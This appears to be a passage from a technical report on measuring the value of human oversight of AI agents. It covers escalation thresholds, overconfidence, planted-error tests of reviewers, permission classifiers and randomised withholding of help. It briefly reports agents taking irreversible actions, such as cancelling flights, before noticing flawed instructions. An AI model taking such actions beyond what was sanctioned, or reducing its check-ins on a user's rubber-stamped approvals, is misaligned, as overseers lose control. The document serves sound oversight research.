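At two requests a day each, the test takes 30 reviewers 20 working days. If they catch 36 of the 60 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 47% to 71%, and it would be wider if some reviewers are much better than others. Planting errors in half the requests would cut the work to 60 reviewer-days, but reviewers would soon expect errors and look harder, so it is safer to add reviewers than to plant errors more often.

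Ordinary records can supplement the planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who disagree with the agent less often over time. Either pattern could mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, or that they have become faster and the agent better. Planted errors can distinguish these explanations. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on the measure if managers use it to judge them.

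The tester can use the detection rate at each threshold to correct the curve from the simulated user. Suppose the airline's agent handles 1,000 bookings a day and gets 100 of them wrong, and one employee reviews whatever it escalates.

| Threshold | Bookings escalated | Errors among them | Corrected by a perfect simulated user | Employee's detection rate | Corrected by the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
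| Strict | 500 | 95 | 95 | 60% | 57 |
| Medium | 100 | 70 | 70 | 80% | 56 |
| Loose | 10 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 4 |

The simulated user corrects 25 more errors a day under the strict threshold than under the medium one. The employee corrects one more, but has to do 400 more reviews. If the employee wrongly rejects even 1% of the correct bookings they review, that is about four good bookings a day under the strict threshold and 0.3 under the medium one, which more than cancels the benefit of the one extra correction.

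## Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, a tester needs to know how success and human effort change with it, and how bad an error is compared with asking a question. In the customer-service tests with question budgets, the first optional question per session raised the reward by 5.8 points per unit of the customer's attention. If we treat the reward as a success rate, that question is worth asking only if a failed task is at least 17 times as bad as using a unit of attention (1/0.058). The ratio must be about 30 to justify a second question and about 60 to justify further ones.

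This method uses only measured results, so it works even if the agent can't estimate how likely it is to be right. But it gives one setting for the average task. An agent that can estimate its chance of success on each task can ask for help with the doubtful ones and do the rest on its own.

### The cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the best threshold for such an agent. Let p be the probability that the agent is right about a case, c_ask the cost of asking a human and c_err the cost of an error. A correct action costs nothing, so acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_err. Asking is cheaper when c_ask < (1 − p) × c_err, or equivalently when

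p < τ*, where τ* = 1 − c_ask/c_err.

Suppose a question costs the invented airline $5 of an employee's time and a wrong booking costs $20 to fix. A question costs a quarter as much as an error, so τ* is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If the agent has a 70% chance of being right, acting alone costs 0.3 × $20 = $6 on average, so it should ask. At 80%, acting alone costs $4 on average, so it should go ahead.

Full autonomy is the best policy when every case meets this threshold. If the agent has at least an 80% chance of getting its hardest booking right, it should never ask at these prices, even though it will get some bookings wrong. An average of 80% is not enough, because the average may combine bookings at 99% with others at 50%. Full autonomy is also right when a question is as burdensome as the error it would prevent, since τ* is then zero. For example, if an agent gives a draft file the wrong name,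 the user can probably rename it as quickly as answer a question about it.

The rule assumes that the human is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. If the helper is right with probability q, the threshold for a finished piece of work becomes

τ = q − c_ask/c_err.

The airline's threshold falls from 75% to 65% if the employee is right 90% of the time, and to 35% if the employee is right 60% of the time. If questions were free, the agent should ask whenever its own chance of being right, p, is lower than the helper's, q, which is a special case of the break-even failure rate. q should be the helper's accuracy on the escalated cases, at the number of requests the threshold produces, because an overloaded helper makes more mistakes.

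The rule also treats cases as independent. A question is worth more than the formula implies if its answer settles many later cases, as when a traveller says that they always want economy. It's worth less if it keeps the employee from answering another agent. Finally, the rule requires that the costs are known and that the agent's confidence is calibrated, so that it is right in 75% of the cases where it gives itself a 75% chance of being right.

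### The thresholds that models already have

Many agents have no explicit threshold, because the language model decides when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the implicit thresholds of eight models on four kinds of recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

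They varied that accuracy and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They then fitted a straight line and took the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time as its implicit threshold. The last column below uses the cost rule in reverse to show how many times as bad as a question an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
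|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. These values are extrapolations, and some models' actual curves weren't straight or even steadily falling. Still, thresholds vary widely between models, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicts its threshold. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much more autonomous system without choosing to.

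DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the accuracy figure from the prompt and measuring how often the model then escalated. A model that escalated as often as it had when the prompt included a figure of 90% presumably estimated its own accuracy at about 90%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

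They then tried to move two models to the 75% threshold by telling them in the prompt that an error costs four times as much as escalating, by allowing them more reasoning, or by doing both. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the cheaper choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| States the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allows more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
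| States the costs and allows more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone had much effect on Qwen. With more reasoning, Qwen made more accurate predictions but also escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked best. After training on worked solutions that took the accuracy from the prompt and computed the expected cost, Qwen almost always chose the option with the lower expected cost, even on the film data, which was not used in training. Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, however, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it chose the lower-cost option in only 48% to 68% of cases. It had learned to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, and deployed agents are rarely given that number. The models tested were also small or older and made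 yes-or-no predictions, so the specific thresholds won't carry over to current agents.

### Overconfidence relaxes the threshold

An agent whose confidence is too high by μ escalates when p + μ < τ, or equivalently when p < τ − μ. If an airline sets the threshold at 75% for an agent that is overconfident by 15 points, the effective threshold is 60%. The agent then makes bookings that have a 60% to 75% chance of being right, at an expected cost of $5 to $8 each, when asking would have cost $5. A new model that is more confident than the old one but no more accurate will therefore ask less often at the same 75% setting.

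Shaikh's simulation shows the same effect. It gave some tasks that the small model would fail almost no warning signs, the same as tasks it would complete. As the share of these disguised failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the small model was no better at the tasks, because the disguised failures seldom triggered a handover.

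Overconfidence on long tasks can be much larger than 15 points. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents fix 100 software problems, then asked a second copy of the same model how likely each fix was to be correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
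| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A consistent bias is easy to correct if the designer has records of past results. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates cut its average calibration error from 42 points to one. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to give successes higher scores than failures. Rescaling does not improve discrimination. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.94 for the critic that lowered success and 0.5 for guessing. Its corrected estimates would nearly all lie close to 35%, so moving the threshold would have little effect except near that value. A threshold of 75% would send almost everything to a person, and one of 20% almost nothing.

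When Kaddour and colleagues told the second copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although with 100 tasks the increase could be due to chance. Training can also improve estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent for stating a confidence that matches the eventual outcome. On simulated household chores, the agent learned to recognise early which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A threshold on that confidence could send hard tasks to a person, but it probably wouldn't catch an occasional failure on an easier one.

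### A threshold with a guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from robotics that doesn't need calibrated confidence. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. The language models used in the paper are long obsolete, but the idea still applies.

If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, a language model lists possible actions and gives each a confidence score. The robot keeps every action that scores above a cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

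To set the cutoff, the designer collects example situations with known right answers and records the model's confidence in the right action for each. With 99 examples and an acceptable failure rate of 15%, the cutoff is the 15th-lowest of these confidence scores. A new situation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the right action has at least an 85% chance of scoring at or above the cutoff. If the person picks the right action whenever the robot offers it, and the robot can carry it out, the robot succeeds at least 85% of the time.

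This works even with inaccurate scores, which only make the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. In 50 trials, a real robot arm sorting food succeeded 74% of the time against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. It was far from autonomous, asking for help at least once in 92% of the trials.

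Conformal prediction suits a designer who knows what success rate they need but can't quantify how bad an error would be. Its main condition is that new cases resemble the examples used to set the threshold. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which applies the method to current language models, still relies on this condition. The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases, so a robot that meets an 85% target could fail every time on one rare type of request.

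### When to ask during a long task

So far the agent has made a single decision, but during a long task it can either ask now or continue and learn more about how the work is going. Shaikh treats this choice as an optimal stopping problem. At each of 40 steps, a small model updates its estimated chance of success and either continues, at a small cost, or hands over to a larger model.

In the simulation, the small model succeeds 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. The penalty is 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each step. A short-sighted rule compares handing over now with working to the end. Its threshold at the first step is 83%, above the 60% estimated chance of success at which every task starts, so it hands over 62% of tasks after seeing almost no evidence. The best rule has a threshold of only 2% to 8% for most of the task, because another step adds little penalty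 and provides useful evidence, but its threshold rises to 75% at the final step. In total, the best rule hands over 40% of tasks, compared with 68% for the short-sighted rule, and is right more often (96.0% of the time against 93.4%).

Shaikh tried a simpler version, with the threshold fixed at 50%, on 257 real programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% alone and 74.7% when it could hand over to a larger model, which it did on 37% of tasks. Both setups generated about the same number of words because the small model abandoned many hopeless attempts early, but the larger model's words cost more to produce. This test used another AI system as the helper, not a human, and didn't try the changing threshold, so the evidence for changing the threshold comes only from simulation.

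A count of failures, like the one in the Minecraft agent, can also be a sound basis for asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study an agent that lacks a fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records or ask its manager. Let h be the chance that the records contain the fact and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

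s(k) = hα(1 − α)^k / [1 − h + h(1 − α)^k].

With h at 60% and α at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the fifth 4.3% and the sixth 2.2%. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there.

An agent with nothing else to do needs two thresholds on k, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching while it waits for the reply. Suppose a search costs 0.1, the manager's answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, and the manager is available half the time, so the average wait is two periods. Finding the fact saves the cost of the answer and the average wait, 1 + 2 = 3, so another search while waiting is worthwhile if 3 × s(k) > 0.1. This is true of the fifth search but not the sixth. When to ask depends on the separate cost of interrupting the manager. If that cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while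 it waits. If it is 8, the agent should ask after three failures, and if it is 60, after six.

An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. In one example, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the manager has to answer a question from 50% to 75%, but asking early is still the best policy. Asking few questions is therefore not a goal in itself.

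### Several agents and one person

When several agents share one person, each question also delays the others. The simplest correction is to add the cost of that delay to the cost of asking. If each of the airline's $5 questions also causes $3 of delay for other agents, the threshold falls from 75% to 1 − 8/20, or 60%.

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no correction made agent by agent is always optimal, and give an example. Task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance of settling it. If those are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. Adding a task C that only the person can settle reverses that order, even though A and B are unchanged. The person should then answer B first while A's agent searches, because the search will probably settle A and leave the person free for C.

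Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and adds up the costs of these delays. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. This was 18% to 31% lower than the average cost of simple rules such as always asking, or searching once and then asking. They also tested the policy with real language-model agents on purchasing tasks and a scripted manager. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches had a high cost, its total cost was 11.2% lower than that of a policy that ignored the delays between tasks. The reduction varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, but the model predicted a similar figure of 9.4%. When the manager was always available and searches had a high cost, the two policies had the same total cost.

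The model leaves out errors. Its agents never guess, and every answer is correct, so an agent that never asks and can't find the fact never finishes. The model can help a designer schedule questions but not decide when an agent can do without them.

### Rare errors that cannot be undone

The cost rule and a success rate both weight every error equally, which is misleading if a few errors are far worse than the rest. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

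Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agent actions on the company's public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose the airline handles 10,000 requests and the same share, 80, involve cancelling a ticket that nobody can reissue. Suppose also that an ordinary error costs $20 and a wrong cancellation costs $5,000. On ordinary requests, the employee's help fixes as many bookings as it ruins.

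| Threshold | Questions | Ordinary errors | Wrong cancellations | Success | Cost if every error is priced at $20 | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,500 | 998 | 2 | 90.0% | $27,500 | $37,460 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 998 | 5 | 90.0% | $25,060 | $49,960 |
| Loose | 500 | 998 | 12 | 89.9% | $22,700 | $82,460 |
| Never asks | 0 | 998 | 24 | 89.8% | $20,440 | $139,960 |

Full autonomy costs nearly four times as much as the strict threshold because wrong cancellations rise from two to 24. It looks like the cheapest choice when every error has the same price, and success falls by only 0.2 points. Even 10,000 independent requests at each setting would not reliably detect that fall, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.8 points. A benchmark of 100 such requests would contain only about one cancellation.

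It's more practical to have the agent ask about every cancellation, however confident it is, than to give cancellations their own threshold. The cost rule would set that threshold at 1 − 5/5,000, or 99.9%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is that reliable, a tester would need about 3,000 cancellations without an error, which would take 375,000 requests at this rate of cancellations. If the employee catches as many wrong cancellations as under the strict threshold, the airline can let the agent handle everything else alone. It would then pay for 80 questions instead of 1,500, and the total cost would be $30,360, less than any total in the table.

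A separate check has to enforce this, because agents don't reliably take more care when an action changes something. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one safe to carry out and one with a flaw that should make the agent refuse or ask. The models correctly held back on 58.5% of the flawed tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only involved providing information. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Asking the user at that point can't restore the ticket, so the check has to come before the action.

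*Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step limits every later correction, which is a reason not to use Shaikh's very low early thresholds on tasks that contain such a step. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only changing the tools, not better models or better planning, can make a step easier to undo. If the airline's software held each cancelled seat for an hour, an employee could reverse a mistake within that time. If that brought the cost of a wrong cancellation down to $20, the 75% threshold would be right for cancellations too.

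## Checking the value of oversight in live service

Before launch, a tester can run every booking twice, once with the employee's help and once without it. In live service, each booking happens only once, so if the agent escalates and the employee helps, nobody finds out what the agent would have done alone. Comparing escalated bookings with the others doesn't measure the value of the employee's help, because the agent escalates the hard ones.

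Suppose the invented airline handles 1,000 bookings in a week and its agent escalates 200. With help, 150 of those 200 (75%) come out right, compared with 760 of the other 800 (95%). If the agent alone would have got only 80 of the 200 right, help added 70 correct bookings out of 1,000, so the value of oversight is 7 points. Comparing the 75% and 95% success rates would wrongly suggest that help lowers success by 20 points.

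The airline can't tell from its records which is true. They contain the share of bookings that are escalated (e) and the success rate of those bookings with help (a), but not the rate at which the same bookings would have succeeded without help (b). With e at 20% and a at 75%, the value of oversight could be anywhere from −5 points, if the agent would have got all 200 escalated bookings right without help, to +15 points, if it would have got none right.

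Trends over time can also mislead if the threshold has changed, for example if the airline used a stricter one the week before with the same mix of bookings.

| Threshold | Escalated bookings right | Other bookings right | All bookings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 340 of 400 (85%) | 576 of 600 (96%) | 916 of 1,000 (91.6%) |
| Relaxed | 150 of 200 (75%) | 760 of 800 (95%) | 910 of 1,000 (91.0%) |

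The employee's accuracy falls by ten points, although they work as well as before, because only the hard bookings still reach them. Under the relaxed threshold, the agent handles 200 easier bookings, on which it is right 92% of the time and the employee had been right 95% of the time.

### A field experiment at Alibaba

Random assignment avoids this selection problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. It covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, all workers handled their chats themselves. For the next 17 days, a randomly chosen 302 of them supervised an AI agent on standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats, and handled the rest as before. The other 345 continued without the agent.

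The agent identified the problem, questioned the customer and followed the company's standard procedures. One monitoring program checked for signs of frustration and another for requests beyond the agent's abilities. Either could hand the chat to the worker, who could also step in on their own judgment. After a handover, the worker finished the chat.

| Chats | Length | Customers who returned with the same problem within a week | Rating (1 to 5) |
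|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Suitable for the agent | −15% | No clear change | −0.412 |
| Left to workers | −2% | No clear change | +0.091 |

The agent saved time but displeased customers. It is unclear whether it also solved fewer problems, because a second analysis, by the hour instead of by the day, found 2.5 points more repeat contacts in the chats suitable for the agent. Workers with an agent gave their other chats more attention, switching away from them less often, and their ratings in those chats rose slightly. A comparison restricted to the agent's chats would not have shown that benefit.

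Wang, Zhu and colleagues then divided 11,069 of the agent's chats by type of escalation. They matched each chat with one that a worker without an agent had handled, based on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the histories of the customer and worker.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
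| Technical escalation | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

When the problem was technical, the worker's help brought quality up to the level of a chat that a worker had handled throughout, though it took longer. When the customer was already frustrated, help came late and did much less good. Workers also made less effort in those chats, sending 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and taking the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that workers give up on chats they think they can't save, and that earlier intervention would prevent this. If so, the frustration monitor needed a stricter threshold, so that it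 escalated chats sooner.

The results by type are less reliable than the overall ones because they depend on matching rather than random assignment. A customer who would have lost patience with anybody may open with the same polite message as a more patient one. The emotional escalations include only chats that went badly, while their matches include some that went well, so part of the 0.928-point fall may come from differences between the customers. Workers also chose which chats to enter, so the smaller fall in those chats doesn't prove that stepping in early helps.

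The 0.858-point fall in ratings for chats without an escalation is harder to explain away, because these chats went smoothly enough to trigger neither monitor, which should have favoured the agent. Weighting each type by its share of chats gives an average fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison. About two-thirds of that average fall comes from chats that no worker took over. These customers returned no more often than others, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's manner. An escalation rule based on unsolved problems and open frustration would not catch this dissatisfaction.

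The experiment compares a supervised agent with humans working alone, so it doesn't measure how the agent performs without human help. The 35% of chats without an escalation don't provide that measurement, because an autonomous agent would also have to finish the other 65%, including many requests beyond its abilities. Measuring it would have required a third group of chats, in which the agent continued after the monitors raised an alarm.

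Pay may also have affected the results. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats left to them, but their pay for chats suitable for the agent depended only on volume, so they had a reason to focus their effort on the chats that earned the bonus. Pay doesn't explain why they tried harder after technical escalations than after emotional ones, since it was the same for both.

### What usage records show

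Most companies have only usage records for checking the value of oversight. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, is among the largest analyses of such records. At the time, the agent asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

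Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The first figure covers sessions in general and the second only the hardest tasks, so together they don't establish that the agent needs less oversight. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. Since nobody assigned sessions to more or less intervention, the figures also can't show what the remaining 3.3 interventions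 contributed.

Interventions can fall because the agent has improved or because the work has changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, during which the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Suppose a debugging session needs six interventions and any other session needs two. The average would then fall from 3.3 to 2.8 even if the agent stayed the same. The work in these sessions probably didn't get easier overall, since the estimated market value of the average task rose by 27%, but value is only a rough guide to difficulty.

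The users may have changed too. In the same data, the agent took about 12 actions per prompt from an expert and about five per prompt from a novice. If more users are experts, or if the same users get better at giving instructions, the agent will do more between interventions even if it has not improved.

The worrying explanation is that people have stopped paying attention. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to make public, offers some evidence. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote virtually all the code, known as vibe coding, compared with 56% in sessions where both wrote code. But the vibe-coded work introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. A higher acceptance rate can therefore go with less secure code, although the two kinds of session may have involved different projects and people.

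*SWE-chat* also shows that the measured rate of oversight depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, whereas Anthropic found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted. After about 46% of prompts, users waited for the agent to finish and then told it what to correct. Counting only interruptions would miss nearly all of these corrections. It would also miss supervision by users who watch without stepping in. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

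### Whether approval is real

By August 2026 Anthropic had looked more directly at whether users pay attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with those requests switched off. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading. Users are capable of refusing, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes.

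Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most permission requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
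|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Once the classifier is in place, a human reviewer would have stopped only six more dangerous commands out of 1,053, or 0.6%. For this kind of error, even a system with the strictest threshold, which asks for approval at every step, performs almost like a fully autonomous one.

The testers were not working on their own projects, where a deleted file would have mattered to them, so they may have been less careful than usual. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits the laboratory evidence on fatigue, but the testers who worked through long sessions may also have differed from the rest.

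The same announcement includes a much weaker comparison from live use. Among sessions flagged for review by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Nobody assigned users to either mode, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so the order could reverse across all sessions. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, flagged sessions with such an action would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all classifier sessions.

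Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that an agent be described as supervised only if human approval has been tested. Their draft standard has five levels of autonomy. At level T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A bank can't claim T2 just because its software has an approval button. If the records show that reviewers approve whatever the agent proposes, the agent counts as T3.

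The evidence for T2 includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen names the specific account or file that the action will affect. Independently checking a sample of decisions shows how good the reviews are. The bank also tests its reviewers with planted errors, which it blocks before they take effect. At T3, the tests cover the handover instead: whether the agent asks at the right moments, how long the person takes to respond and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

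Hsu and colleagues don't yet have cut-offs for these measures and acknowledge that these will need testing in the field. Until then, planted errors are the surest way to tell whether a fast reviewer is being careless.

### Withholding help at random

Planted errors measure how well people catch mistakes, but not how often the agent would have made them. The direct way to estimate the missing b is to withhold help at random. When the escalation rule triggers on a low-stakes booking, the airline's software could have the agent continue alone with a one-in-ten chance. Because these bookings are chosen at random from those that would otherwise get help, their success rate estimates b.

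Suppose that over ten weeks the rule triggers on 2,000 of 10,000 low-stakes bookings. The software withholds help from 200 of these, and the agent gets 80 right (40%). With help, it gets 1,350 of the other 1,800 right (75%). Help therefore adds 35 percentage points on escalated bookings, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Since a fifth of all bookings escalate, the value of oversight is about 7 points, give or take 1.4. The experiment causes about 70 extra errors, which cost $1,400 at the earlier price of $20 each. It also saves 200 questions at $5 each, so the net cost is about $400.

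The software should draw the random number when the agent first asks for help, not at the start of every booking. If it drew at the start, four-fifths of the sample would be bookings that never escalate, and the difference to detect would shrink from 35 points to 7. The result of the draw should also apply to the rest of the booking. If the agent can ask again two minutes later, the experiment measures the value of one question rather than of help in general.

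An agent can take part only if it can continue without an answer. The airline should also leave out ticket cancellations and anything else it can't put right, so the result applies only to the kinds of booking included. Because the employee still answers nine requests out of ten, the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if requests became rare. To measure that, the airline has to assign whole groups of employees to different thresholds. Alibaba randomised by worker, so it could detect the effect on the workers' other chats.

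The value of help can also be estimated without withholding any, by comparing bookings just below and just above the threshold. With a minimum confidence of 75%, the agent asks about a booking at 74% and completes one at 76% alone, although the two are probably about equally hard. A sudden difference in success at 75% therefore estimates the value of help there. This estimate is enough to decide whether to move the threshold a little, but it doesn't measure the value of help for bookings at 30%.

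### Replaying escalated cases

When randomly withholding help would be too risky, the tester can save the state of the task at the moment of escalation and let a copy of the agent continue alone in a sandbox, a sealed environment where its actions have no real effects. The customer still gets the employee's help. The tester then compares the real result with the copy's, and can repeat the replay several times to average out luck.

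Parts of this method already exist. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) replays recorded runs of web agents up to a chosen point, inserts a new message from the user and lets the agent continue. Other researchers have turned the sessions in SWE-chat into tasks that an agent can run again with a simulated user. To measure oversight, an evaluator would insert a message saying only that no help is available.

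A replay's reliability depends on how accurately it reproduces the original conditions. It has to use the seat prices from the original moment, and the saved state must exclude anything the employee said or did afterwards, or the replayed agent will benefit from the help it is supposed to lack. If the customer would have had to answer further questions, a language model has to play the customer, which introduces the problems of simulated users.

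The airline can check for these faults by replaying in the sandbox the 200 bookings where it withheld help, because it knows how they ended in live service. If the agent got 40% of them right in service but 55% in the sandbox, the sandbox is too easy, and its results for cancellations probably understate the employee's value.

### Relaxing the threshold in stages

Once the airline knows what help is worth, it can relax the threshold in steps as the agent's record justifies it. It might apply a new threshold to a random tenth of bookings, then to half, keeping the old threshold on the rest for comparison, before applying the new one to all bookings. Without that comparison, a rise in errors during the holiday season would look like an effect of the new threshold. Irreversible or especially sensitive actions should require approval throughout, for the reasons given with the cost rule.

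The airline should decide in advance, and write down, what error count will make it restore the old threshold. Suppose the agent normally gets 5% of its unassisted bookings wrong, and an auditor checks a random 300 of them each week. If the airline restores the old threshold after 24 or more errors, an agent that is no worse than before will trigger the rule by chance in about 2% of weeks, and one whose error rate has doubled will trigger it in about 90%. The airline can expect about one false alarm a year, after which the agent will ask some unnecessary questions. The audit has to include bookings that the agent completed without asking, because complaints would reveal only the errors that customers notice.

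Claude Code has a rule of this kind within a single session. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent returns to manual approval. The rule reacts quickly, but a run of harmful actions that the classifier fails to recognise would never trigger it. Returning to manual approval also relies on people still being able to review the actions, and they may have lost practice in the meantime.

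Some agents could relax the threshold themselves. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that records which of its proposals a developer approves, edits or rejects, and uses the record to decide how often to check in. Its designers have not yet tested it in a controlled study. The approach depends on developers reviewing proposals before approving them. A developer who clicks "approve" out of habit would lead the agent to stop checking in, and its record would look the same as that of an agent whose proposals deserved approval. Planting errors in some proposals could help distinguish these two cases before the threshold is relaxed.

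A good record also goes out of date. Hsu and colleagues list changes that normally cancel an agent's certificate, including a new model or harness that could alter its behaviour, a more consequential type of action, a new field of use and the removal of an important safeguard. In both their worked examples, the certificate lasts one month at most. If the airline replaces its model, the old model's correct bookings are no longer evidence about the new one, and the airline should return to the stricter threshold until it has measured the difference again.
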